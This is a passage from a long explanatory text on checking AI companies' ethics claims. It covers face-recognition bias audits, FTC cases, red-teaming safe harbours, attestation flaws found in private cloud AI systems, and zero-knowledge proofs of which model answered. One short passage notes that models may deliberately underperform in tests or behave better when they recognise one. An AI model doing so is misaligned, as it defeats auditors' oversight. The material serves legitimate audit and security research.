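| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised 93.7% accuracy on these faces, even though its software misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product. The averages hid this disparity, much as pooling clients hid the gaps at pymetrics.

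Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 34.7% error rate, because the set had about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives a margin of roughly six percentage points either way. Photo quality was a better objection, because some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. On these, Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

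The outside testers couldn't tell why the software did worse on darker-skinned faces, and only the companies could check. Darker skin might have caused the errors directly, or it might have been associated with facial shapes and ways of looking male or female that were rare in the training photos.

### What the companies did next

In December 2017 the researchers sent the companies their paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same faces in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon, because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

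| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the improvement didn't come with worse results for everyone else. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

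The table compares three companies that got bad publicity with two that didn't, but it can't show whether the publicity worked, because nobody knows how those two, Amazon and Kairos, performed in 2017. They may have improved by twenty points since then, or not at all. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and Kairos had clearly heard about the first audit, so it makes a poor control group. The two unnamed companies had roughly the same overall error rates in 2018 as the named ones had a year earlier. This is consistent with publicity having worked, but also with the named companies already having been ahead.

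The better evidence that publicity worked is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and that the largest gains came in the group where the audit had found the worst results. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, although some of the gain might be specific to the test. The researchers hadn't given the benchmark to any company, but their paper described it well enough that a company could have rebuilt it from parliamentary websites and tuned its software to those portraits.

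Better results on one task also did not carry over to others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a public testing programme for face recognition, published results for 189 algorithms. In tests of whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM responded to the criticism partly by building a more diverse dataset from images on the photo-sharing site Flickr, which caused a new problem because the people pictured had never agreed to let anyone use their faces for face recognition.

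### What the companies objected to

IBM ran its own version of the test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Most of the difference seems to come from low-confidence answers. IBM counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while the outside testers counted every answer. For example, if software mislabels 14 of 20 low-confidence faces and 3 of 80 high-confidence ones, its error rate is 17% on all 100 faces but under 4% on the high-confidence ones. Both figures are correct, but a customer who acts on every answer will get the higher error rate.

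Amazon objected more strongly. In a January 2019 blog post, Matt Wood, then in charge of AI at Amazon's cloud business, argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis (guessing a person's sex) and that their results couldn't be used to judge facial recognition (matching a face to an identity), which police use. He also said that they had tested an outdated version and hadn't applied the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police. Using the current version and that threshold, he said, Amazon had searched for parliamentarians among a million other faces and found no false matches.

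Wood was right that the two tasks differ, and the error rate for one can't be inferred from the other's. But the NIST results later that year showed that error rates for recognition also differed by race. The researchers had tested the version then on sale, and a later upgrade doesn't change what earlier customers had bought. The point about the threshold was the weakest of the three, because Amazon recommended a threshold but didn't enforce it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, had told reporters that it didn't use one. Dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit in an open letter that spring and asked Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Amazon paused police use in June 2020, the same month IBM left the face recognition market and Microsoft ruled out selling to police until there was a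 federal law. All three acted during nationwide protests over racial justice, so the audits deserve only part of the credit.

### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, did make an explicit ethics claim. It sold face recognition software to manufacturers, and its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart home panel that let people in by their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision's website advertised "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, charged it with making false, misleading or unsupported claims. The main ones, and what the commission alleged in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, were:

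| Claim | Evidence, according to the FTC |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | No supporting tests. On one of NIST's measures, how often software fails to recognise the right person, IntelliVision's algorithms were outside the top 100 in December 2023. |
| Trained on millions of faces | It had used photos of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. |
| Zero gender or racial bias, and able to detect faces of all ethnicities without racial bias | No supporting tests. NIST's results showed error rates that varied with sex and region of birth. |
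| Photos and videos cannot fool the system | Some tests, but not enough for a claim without exceptions, and none that compared demographic groups. |

IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST had posted the results on its website. Customers who knew where to look could have found evidence against two of the four claims, but the advertising stayed up. Published evidence does little unless someone compares it with the advertising, and in this case a regulator had to make the comparison.

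The training claim is different because testing the product wouldn't have settled it, as was also true of Firefly. The FTC could check it because it can demand a company's records whether or not the company agrees.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The FTC didn't have to prove that the software was biased. Under American advertising law, a company that makes an objective claim about a product must already have a reasonable basis for it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. Making the claim without those grounds is therefore deceptive, even if the claim turns out to be true.

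The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" in an advertisement must have such tests. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about health benefits or safety features.

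A company must also test a claim before advertising it. If it advertises an unbiased product in January and first tests it in June, it broke the law in January even if the test shows that the claim was true. The FTC may consider the June results when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be, but it doesn't have to. Approval from an industry's self-regulatory body doesn't automatically protect a company either.

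This rule is useful for ethics claims because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. An outsider who can't show that a system is biased can still ask what tests the company ran. But the rule covers only objective claims, so it probably doesn't apply to a vague slogan such as "committed to responsible AI".

"Zero bias" can also be read in several ways. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners and now its chair, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that equal error rates are only one possible meaning of "unbiased". Other meanings, he wrote, might depend on the developers' intentions or on how carefully they worked. (The tests that hiring vendors use compare selection rates, which is yet another meaning.) But Ferguson held that a company that leaves the word undefined must be able to support every reasonable reading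 of it, which gives companies a good reason to say exactly what they mean. A reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision's weren't equal.

### What the order requires

IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the FTC's announcement, the agency received no public comments on the settlement and approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the terms. For 20 years, with some exceptions, the company may not claim that its face recognition is accurate, effective or unbiased unless, when it makes the claim, it has "competent and reliable testing" to support it. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate.

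The company must also keep detailed records, including:

- the dates, methods and results of all tests
- where the images came from, how many there were and how many different people they showed
- how anyone had altered the images, for example to create new angles or lighting
- any information it collected about the demographics and skin tone of the people shown
- anything that calls the results into question or contradicts them

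The second and third items would expose a repeat of the "millions of faces" claim, and the last means that IntelliVision can't keep only its good results. But the order doesn't require the company to use an outside tester or publish the tests. If IntelliVision advertises unbiased software again, its customers will have to trust that the evidence exists, or that the FTC will ask for it.

The settlement also included no fine for IntelliVision's five years of advertising zero bias. It only required the company to have evidence for future claims. The FTC can seek up to $51,744 for each later violation of a final order.

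### Workado, Pieces and enforcement in 2026

Workado sold a tool that it claimed could tell with 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is barely better than tossing a coin if half the texts are human. The FTC also alleged that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado had said that it also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence before making any new claim, as IntelliVision's order does. Workado also had to email customers about the settlement.

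The Texas attorney general alleged that a much more ambitious figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces Technologies, which makes software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software makes a serious error) of less than 1 in 100,000. Four major Texas hospitals had given Pieces their patients' data. By the rule of dividing three by the number of trials, a company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support that rate, and someone competent would have to check them all.

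The September 2024 settlement gives Pieces a choice between public disclosure and a contracted auditor, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). When Pieces advertises a measurement, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The disclosure option covers only the definition and the method. It would help a hospital understand what Pieces counts as "severe", but the hospital couldn't recalculate the rate without the underlying summaries.

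The settlement lasts five years and includes no financial penalty, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. Pieces told HIPAA Journal, a health privacy news site, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately. Since neither side published the evidence, outsiders can't tell who was right.

FTC enforcement has since become harder to predict. In September 2024 the commission announced Operation AI Comply, a campaign of cases against five companies, including Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set aside its order against Rytr, finding that the original complaint hadn't described a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation (Alston & Bird). The reversal doesn't necessarily threaten the other cases. Rytr was the only one of the five that had divided the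 commissioners 3-2 (Mintz, 2026), and another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), thought similar reversals might be unlikely. Ferguson had dissented on Rytr but voted for the IntelliVision order.

The FTC still brings cases over false claims about AI products. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). That case concerned whether the service did what its sellers said, not fairness.

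According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the commission proposed a policy in July 2026 under which a developer might be deceiving users if it quietly steered a model's outputs towards goals they don't expect, even to comply with state law. This could count against a company that adjusted its outputs to reduce bias, so such a company would be safer if it told users. The proposal would not change the reasonable-basis rule, so a claim like IntelliVision's would still need evidence.

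### What outside testers can't see, and what they risk

Gender Shades worked because a developer could easily test the product from outside, by sending it photos with known answers and counting the mistakes. This kind of test can't reveal what data a company trained its model on, whether it ignored warnings from its own staff, or how customers use the product. Raji and Buolamwini, for example, could measure Amazon's error rates but not how many police forces acted on low-confidence matches.

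Outside testers may also be breaking companies' terms of service, which often forbid fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to get round a product's safeguards. A good audit may need all of these. For years American researchers feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Christo Wilson, who later led the pymetrics audit, was among those who sued the government over this, because they wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* held that merely breaking a website's terms in this way isn't a crime under that law. Companies can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

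A company is more likely to close a researcher's account than to sue, and closing an account costs it almost nothing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' rules against misuse also deter people who are looking for flaws in good faith. They asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. Because misusers could pretend to be researchers, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that suspended researchers could have an independent appeal. Several companies already gave selected researchers access, but a company that chooses its testers can leave out its critics. More than 350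 people signed an open letter supporting the proposals.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the call for legal protection and proposed a shared process for reporting flaws, modelled on computer security, where researchers have long had standard ways to warn software makers. A tester would fill in a standard report with the system, the version, the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Each company would have an open channel for such reports, covering harms like bias as well as security holes. A coordinating body would pass them on to every company that might be affected, because a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. Gender Shades had to improvise much of this, including the private notice to the companies before publication.

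Companies have adopted parts of it, mostly the parts that leave them in control. Anthropic expanded its rewards for finding ways round its models' safeguards in August 2024, but participation was by invitation. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for getting round its protections against biological misuse was limited to approved applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes some sense for biological weapons, but it means the public hears about the testers' findings only if the company allows it. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research that its clients can choose to adopt. Researchers who want to test the systems of a company that hasn't adopted it, for bias or anything else, still depend on that company's goodwill.

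## Private cloud AI: claims that software lets anyone check

Outside testers can count a chatbot's mistakes, but they can't tell from its replies what the company does with their questions, because a server that secretly saves every request gives the same answers as one that deletes them. Customers therefore mostly rely on a contract, which isn't always enough. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security firm Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for paying customers, some affecting requests that customers had marked for "zero data retention". OpenRouter, which forwards requests to such companies, then stopped treating 125 of their endpoints as eligible for zero data retention.

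Apple, Google and Meta each make a bolder claim for one of their AI services, roughly that the servers process a request but nobody, including the company, can read or keep it. Apple was first, promising in *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024 that personal data sent to its new AI servers would not be accessible to anyone except the user, "not even to Apple". All three have let outsiders check parts of the claim, in different ways.

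### How Private Cloud Compute works

An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute. Encryption protects a request on its way there, but the server has to decrypt it to answer, and at that moment whatever software the server is running could copy it. The claim therefore depends on which software that is. Apple's solution, which it explained in a 2024 text that a forum user reposted on ComputerBase, works roughly like this:

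1. Apple publishes each version of the server software as binaries, the form in which a computer runs a program.
2. It computes a short fingerprint of that version, called a hash, and adds it to a public log. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. When a server starts, its security hardware takes a fingerprint of the software that is loading and signs a statement of the result, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is an attestation.
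4. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching entry can open it. If no server matches, the device sends nothing.
5. The server answers and keeps no copy of the request.

The log is useful only if Apple can't quietly rewrite it. A simple way to ensure this is to make each fingerprint cover the one before it. If $e_n$ is the new entry and $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints, then

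$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

where the two bars mean joining the pieces together. If Apple later altered entry 40, $h_{40}$ and every later fingerprint would change, and anyone who had saved an old value would notice. Real logs generally use a tree-shaped version of the same idea, so that a phone can check one entry without downloading all of them.

Apple could still write software that saves requests, but it would have to put that software in the log before any phone would send it data, and a researcher could then find it there. So outsiders can verify something closer to "Apple can't read it without leaving public evidence", which is a little weaker than "not even Apple can read it". Users also have to trust the software on the phone that performs the check, which Apple writes too.

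### What researchers can inspect

In October 2024 Apple publicly released the tools it had earlier given to auditors and a few chosen researchers. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a recent Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory can list the software releases, check the log for consistency, download the binaries and run them in a simulated server. They can also change the software to see how it responds and send questions to demonstration models.

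Binaries are hard to read, so Apple also released the source code for some key components, under a licence that limits its use. One of these components runs on the user's device and enforces the rule about the log. Another filters what a server writes to its activity records, because private data could accidentally leak through them.

Apple pays people who find flaws. In 2024 it offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that could run any code with any permissions. It offered up to $250,000 for getting at a user's request data, or $150,000 if the attack needed a privileged position in the network. Running software that the attestation didn't cover earned $100,000, and finding an accidental leak caused by a configuration mistake earned $50,000. Rewards of this size give skilled people a reason to look for problems sooner, whereas IntelliVision went on advertising zero bias while its poor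 results were on NIST's website.

But a simulated server on a Mac can't show what is in the data centre. For that, researchers depend on the attestation, and on Apple's own servers, Apple makes both the privacy claim and the chips that the attestation relies on. A contracted auditor covers some of this gap. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the "provisioning system", which presumably prepares servers for service, for the year to July 2025. Its opinion appears in Apple's *SOC 3* (2025), a standard type of report for general readers that omits the auditor's detailed tests.

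In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres to run larger models that it had built with Google's technology. These servers combine NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against compromised hardware. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine, and it requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to attest to the software wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Apple therefore no longer vouches for itself, but the system relies on more companies.

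Apple promised to publish all the binaries for these servers too, and to let researchers in its bounty programme work on live ones. But it said the new servers would get all the protections only gradually, during a preview in the summer of 2026. Early users therefore had less protection than the claim implies, and Apple didn't list which protections would come late.

### Google's Private AI Compute

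Google launched its counterpart in November 2025. It powers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the phones' Recorder app, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the system isolates each user's data in its own virtual machine, encrypts memory and prevents staff from logging in to the AI chips to type commands. Other companies operate relays that hide the internet address each request came from.

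Google published a technical brief that links to open code for some parts of the system, including Oak, which sets up the encrypted session. It also hired NCC Group, a security firm, for an outside opinion. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a series of reviews of "selected aspects" of the system, beginning with its architecture. InfoQ (2025) reported that the later work covered the encryption in Oak and the relays, and that NCC Group had found the design in line with privacy and security guidelines.

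NCC Group found that small timing differences at the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates so much noise. OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* adds that the reviewers found flaws in the attestation mechanism that an attacker could use to disrupt the service. These findings are useful, but readers mostly have to accept NCC Group's judgement and Google's rating of the risk. NCC Group's full report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), carries a notice that the company's services do "not guarantee the security of a system".

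### What Meta's auditors found

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, can't read them. Summarising a long group chat with AI would normally mean sending Meta the text. Meta built Private Processing to avoid this. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Meta (2025) set itself the requirement that users and researchers "must be able to audit" the system's behaviour and independently verify its guarantees.

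According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on WhatsApp summaries, two outside companies run parts of the system. Cloudflare keeps the public log, and Fastly relays requests so that Meta doesn't see who sent them. The log covers the software images as well as fingerprints of the AI model's standing instructions. The instructions matter because one such as "flag any message about politics" could break users' trust without any change to the software.

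Meta hired two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, and both published their reports. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, according to CyberInsider. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that NCC Group found 21 issues and Trail of Bits found 28. Trail of Bits rated eight of its issues as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025).

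Several of the serious ones were holes in the attestation itself. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits explains four of them:

- **Settings outside the fingerprint.** The server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.
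- **False hardware.** The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware. An attacker could have listed a fake device with permission to read the protected memory.
- **Unverified patch levels.** The system trusted the firmware's own report of which security updates it had. Firmware that an attacker had already compromised could have claimed to be up to date.
- **Reusable statements.** An attestation carried nothing to show that it was fresh. Someone who broke into one server once could have saved its statement and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere and shown the old statement to every user who connected.

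Meta fixed the last flaw by including in each attestation a random number from the user's own connection, so that an old attestation no longer matches. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons in the public report.

Public disclosure would probably not have caught these problems as early. Neither a user's phone nor a researcher comparing fingerprints with the log would have detected the first two flaws. Contracted auditors found the problems before launch, in a mechanism that is supposed to make such auditors less necessary. But because Trail of Bits published the details, other companies can look for the same mistakes in their own systems, and Trail of Bits expects that they will find them.

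Outsiders must be able to rebuild the software from the source code they have read and get exactly the same fingerprint as the one in the log. Otherwise, the server could be running a program built from different code. Exact rebuilding remains a largely unsolved problem. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

### What still depends on the chip maker

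The three claims rest on different mixtures of evidence:

| System | Evidence that outsiders can check | What hired firms examined | Whose hardware users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Binaries, log, some source code, a simulated server | Controls over provisioning (Ernst & Young) | Apple; on Google Cloud, NVIDIA, Intel and Google |
| Google Private AI Compute | Technical brief, open code for some parts | Architecture, session encryption, relay (NCC Group) | Google and its chip suppliers |
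| Meta Private Processing | Log of software images and AI instructions | Whole service before launch (NCC Group and Trail of Bits) | AMD and NVIDIA |

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it, and the chip maker controls how those keys get into the chips. InfoQ quotes a commenter who worried that a manufacturer could share access if it wanted to or if a government compelled it. Inspecting the published software images would not reveal such sharing.

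Trail of Bits warns that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and researchers have published such attacks on both AMD's and Intel's sealed environments. These designs assume that an attacker will have trouble getting to the machine, but private cloud AI is supposed to keep data even from the operator, who has physical access. Meta responded by restricting which individual processors the system accepts, which helps against a machine rigged by an outsider but less against Meta itself.

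So the claim "nobody, including us" is too strong for any of the three. Apple has published the most evidence about its software, and the public knows more about the defects in Meta's system than about those in the other two, but neither fact shows which is safest. Still, a customer of any of them has much more evidence than a customer who has only a contractual promise of zero retention.

### Is the tested model the one that customers get?

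The same method could support other ethics claims. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot for bias in March, and in April the company replaces it with a cheaper or retrained model but keeps quoting the March result. Neither customers nor the auditor can easily tell. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves.

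A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A company can publish a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them. It must then show that the model with that fingerprint is both the one that was tested and the one customers are using. Researchers have tried two methods, one using sealed hardware and the other using mathematics.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used sealed hardware to run audits. The auditor loads the test questions and the grading program in encrypted form, the company loads its model, and neither sees what the other supplied. This protects the company's trade secrets and stops it from training the model on the questions. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later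 asks the model something, the hardware can sign the reply together with the model's fingerprint and audit score.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's sealed hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The prototype was also about 110 times slower. Amazon's sealed hardware has no graphics chip, which multiplied the price by about 22, and the sealing roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that sealed graphics chips could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

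The model had to be compressed to fit into the sealed memory. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% right, compared with 58.9% for the original on the graphics chip, although part of the gap came from other settings. The design lets a company have the compressed version audited but serve the full one, with proof that the compressed version was made from the full one. That seems risky for an ethics claim, because nobody has shown that compression leaves bias or safety unchanged in every model.

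Everyone involved must also trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. The parties could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware and believe the result from whichever vendor they trust, but then a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another that it has carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. For an AI reply, the claim has the form

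$$F(x, w) = y$$

where $x$ is the customer's question, $w$ the secret weights, $F$ the procedure for running the model and $y$ the reply. The checker knows $x$ and $y$ and has a fingerprint of $w$, but never sees $w$ itself.

The usual technique is to translate the whole computation into polynomials, expressions such as $3x^2 + 2x + 1$ but with perhaps millions of terms. The prover commits to its polynomials, which means that it can't change them later. The checker then tests them at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. If the checker picks from $q$ possible points, a false computation slips through with a probability of at most

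$$\frac{d}{q}$$

With a degree of one million and $10^{76}$ points, a realistic number, the chance is one in $10^{70}$, so the checker can be almost certain without repeating the work. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the checker can't learn anything about the weights from the values at the tested points.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applied this to training data, which outsiders can't check by using a product. In its system, ZKAudit, a company publishes fingerprints of its dataset and its finished model, with a proof that training on that dataset produced the model. An outsider then asks a question about the data or the model, and the company answers with a proof that the answer is correct.

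One of their audits asked whether a film recommender was hiding an item by ranking it lower than the model's own scores implied. The auditors estimated the item's true rank from a random sample. For a margin of error $\varepsilon$ at 90% confidence, a standard formula gives the sample size:

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/0.1)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An audit with a margin of five percentage points takes 600 samples and $0.42 in proof costs, rising to 14,979 samples and $10.59 for a margin of one point. A more thorough audit, which involved training the recommender twice to measure the effect of changing its inputs, cost $8,456.

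For a copyright audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used ZKAudit to prove that none of 1,020 flower photographs in a training set resembled a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents a photograph, and they estimate that proving how an image model was trained would cost at least a few hundred dollars more. Such evidence could have helped with Adobe's claim about Firefly. But at the same rate, an audit of 100 million pictures would cost over $10 million, and the image models they used were small enough to run on a phone. The proof also wouldn't show that Adobe held a valid licence for each picture, or that a picture in its stock library hadn't come from Midjourney. The researchers acknowledge that ZKAudit reveals a model's general design and doesn't detect tampering with the data before the company commits to it.

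### FlashProve

Large language models were out of reach for years. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best zero-knowledge checks at thousands of times slower than simply running the model. In August a start-up called Attestable reported much better speeds for a model with 31 billion weights, but it released nothing that would let others repeat the measurement, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. (For a company selling verification, this was an odd omission.)

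On 2 November 2026, a team from Anthropic and several universities and companies released FlashProve and its code in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The company running the model first spends about 39 minutes preparing a fingerprint that works for roughly 16 million requests. A single NVIDIA H100, a high-end graphics chip, can then prove about 110 tokens a second. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

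A customer can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights, but must download 18.78 megabytes per request. Proving a reply takes the company 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as producing it. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, each request can have at most 1,024 tokens of context. That is too short for most long conversations, probably including the ten-minute chats with the Kumma bear that led to child-safety failures.

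An overhead of 72 times would be ruinous for every reply, but an auditor may not need every reply. FlashProve produces its proofs afterwards, so the auditor could collect replies first and only then choose which ones the company must prove. Suppose the company secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of replies. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of missing all of the substitutes is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

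so the auditor would catch the company about 95% of the time. At full length, those 60 proofs would take one H100 about nine minutes. If the company instead proved one reply in every thousand for its customers, it would need only about 7% to 9% more computing. The company mustn't be able to guess which replies the auditor will pick, and a missing proof has to count as a failure.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compared the methods and similarly matched each to a different use. Full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where people want evidence they can recheck later without trusting a chip. Proving only a sample works better for a constant stream of requests. Sealed hardware suits people who are willing to trust the chip.

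FlashProve is still a prototype. The team proved its main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so a person still has to compare them. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. However, the highest levels of assurance in a proposed scheme for AI auditors may need tools like it. For now, an evaluator who wants to know whether customers get the tested model has to trust the company.

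### What a proof can't settle

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes. FlashProve can show which weights produced a reply, but it can't show that the company didn't keep a copy of the question, so it doesn't help verify the privacy claims of Apple, Google and Meta. It also doesn't cover a filter that blocks harmful replies after the model has written them. A company could pass a safety test with its filter on, switch the filter off for customers and still prove truthfully that the same model was answering. An auditor would need the fingerprint to include the filter and the model's standing instructions. The fingerprint in WhatsApp's log includes the instructions.

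A model can behave differently in testing and in use even if its weights are identical. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in tests. A model that could recognise a safety test might likewise behave better during it, while its fingerprint stayed the same.

The choice of test matters most. With a zero-knowledge proof, pymetrics could have shown that its pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 without revealing any applicant's data. The proof would have been correct, but it would have hidden the adverse impact in individual positions. The researchers who found that impact needed the records themselves and the freedom to run calculations the company hadn't proposed.

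## Scoring what AI companies choose to publish

Apple published the software of its AI servers, although no law required it to. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that any company with something good to show should publish it voluntarily, and that buyers can then assume the worst about companies that stay silent. If this held for AI companies, buyers would have little need for auditors or disclosure laws, because they could look at what each company had published. Researchers have since scored AI companies on what they publish, which makes it possible to test the argument.

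### Why silence should mean the worst

Suppose many companies sell chatbots whose safety for children is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. Buyers pay in proportion to the safety they expect.

If every company is silent, buyers assume the average, 50. A company at 80 is then getting too little for its product, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. Buyers now know that the silent companies lie between 0 and 50, and assume 25. That gives companies between 25 and 50 a reason to publish, the assumption drops to 12.5, and so on. After $n$ rounds the only companies still silent are those below

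$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

which is less than 1 after seven rounds. Eventually only the very worst company has nothing to gain from publishing, and silence amounts to a confession. Economists call this unravelling. (The rounds are just a way to explain it. Buyers who followed the reasoning would assume the worst of silent companies from the start.)

This works only if companies can't publish false numbers. If a company whose true score is 10 can claim 90 as easily as one whose true score is 90, buyers learn nothing from the claim.

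Publishing also has to be cheap. Suppose it costs a company as much as losing $c$ points of safety would, and that companies below some level $t$ stay silent. Buyers value the silent ones at $t/2$, so a company exactly at $t$ breaks even by publishing when

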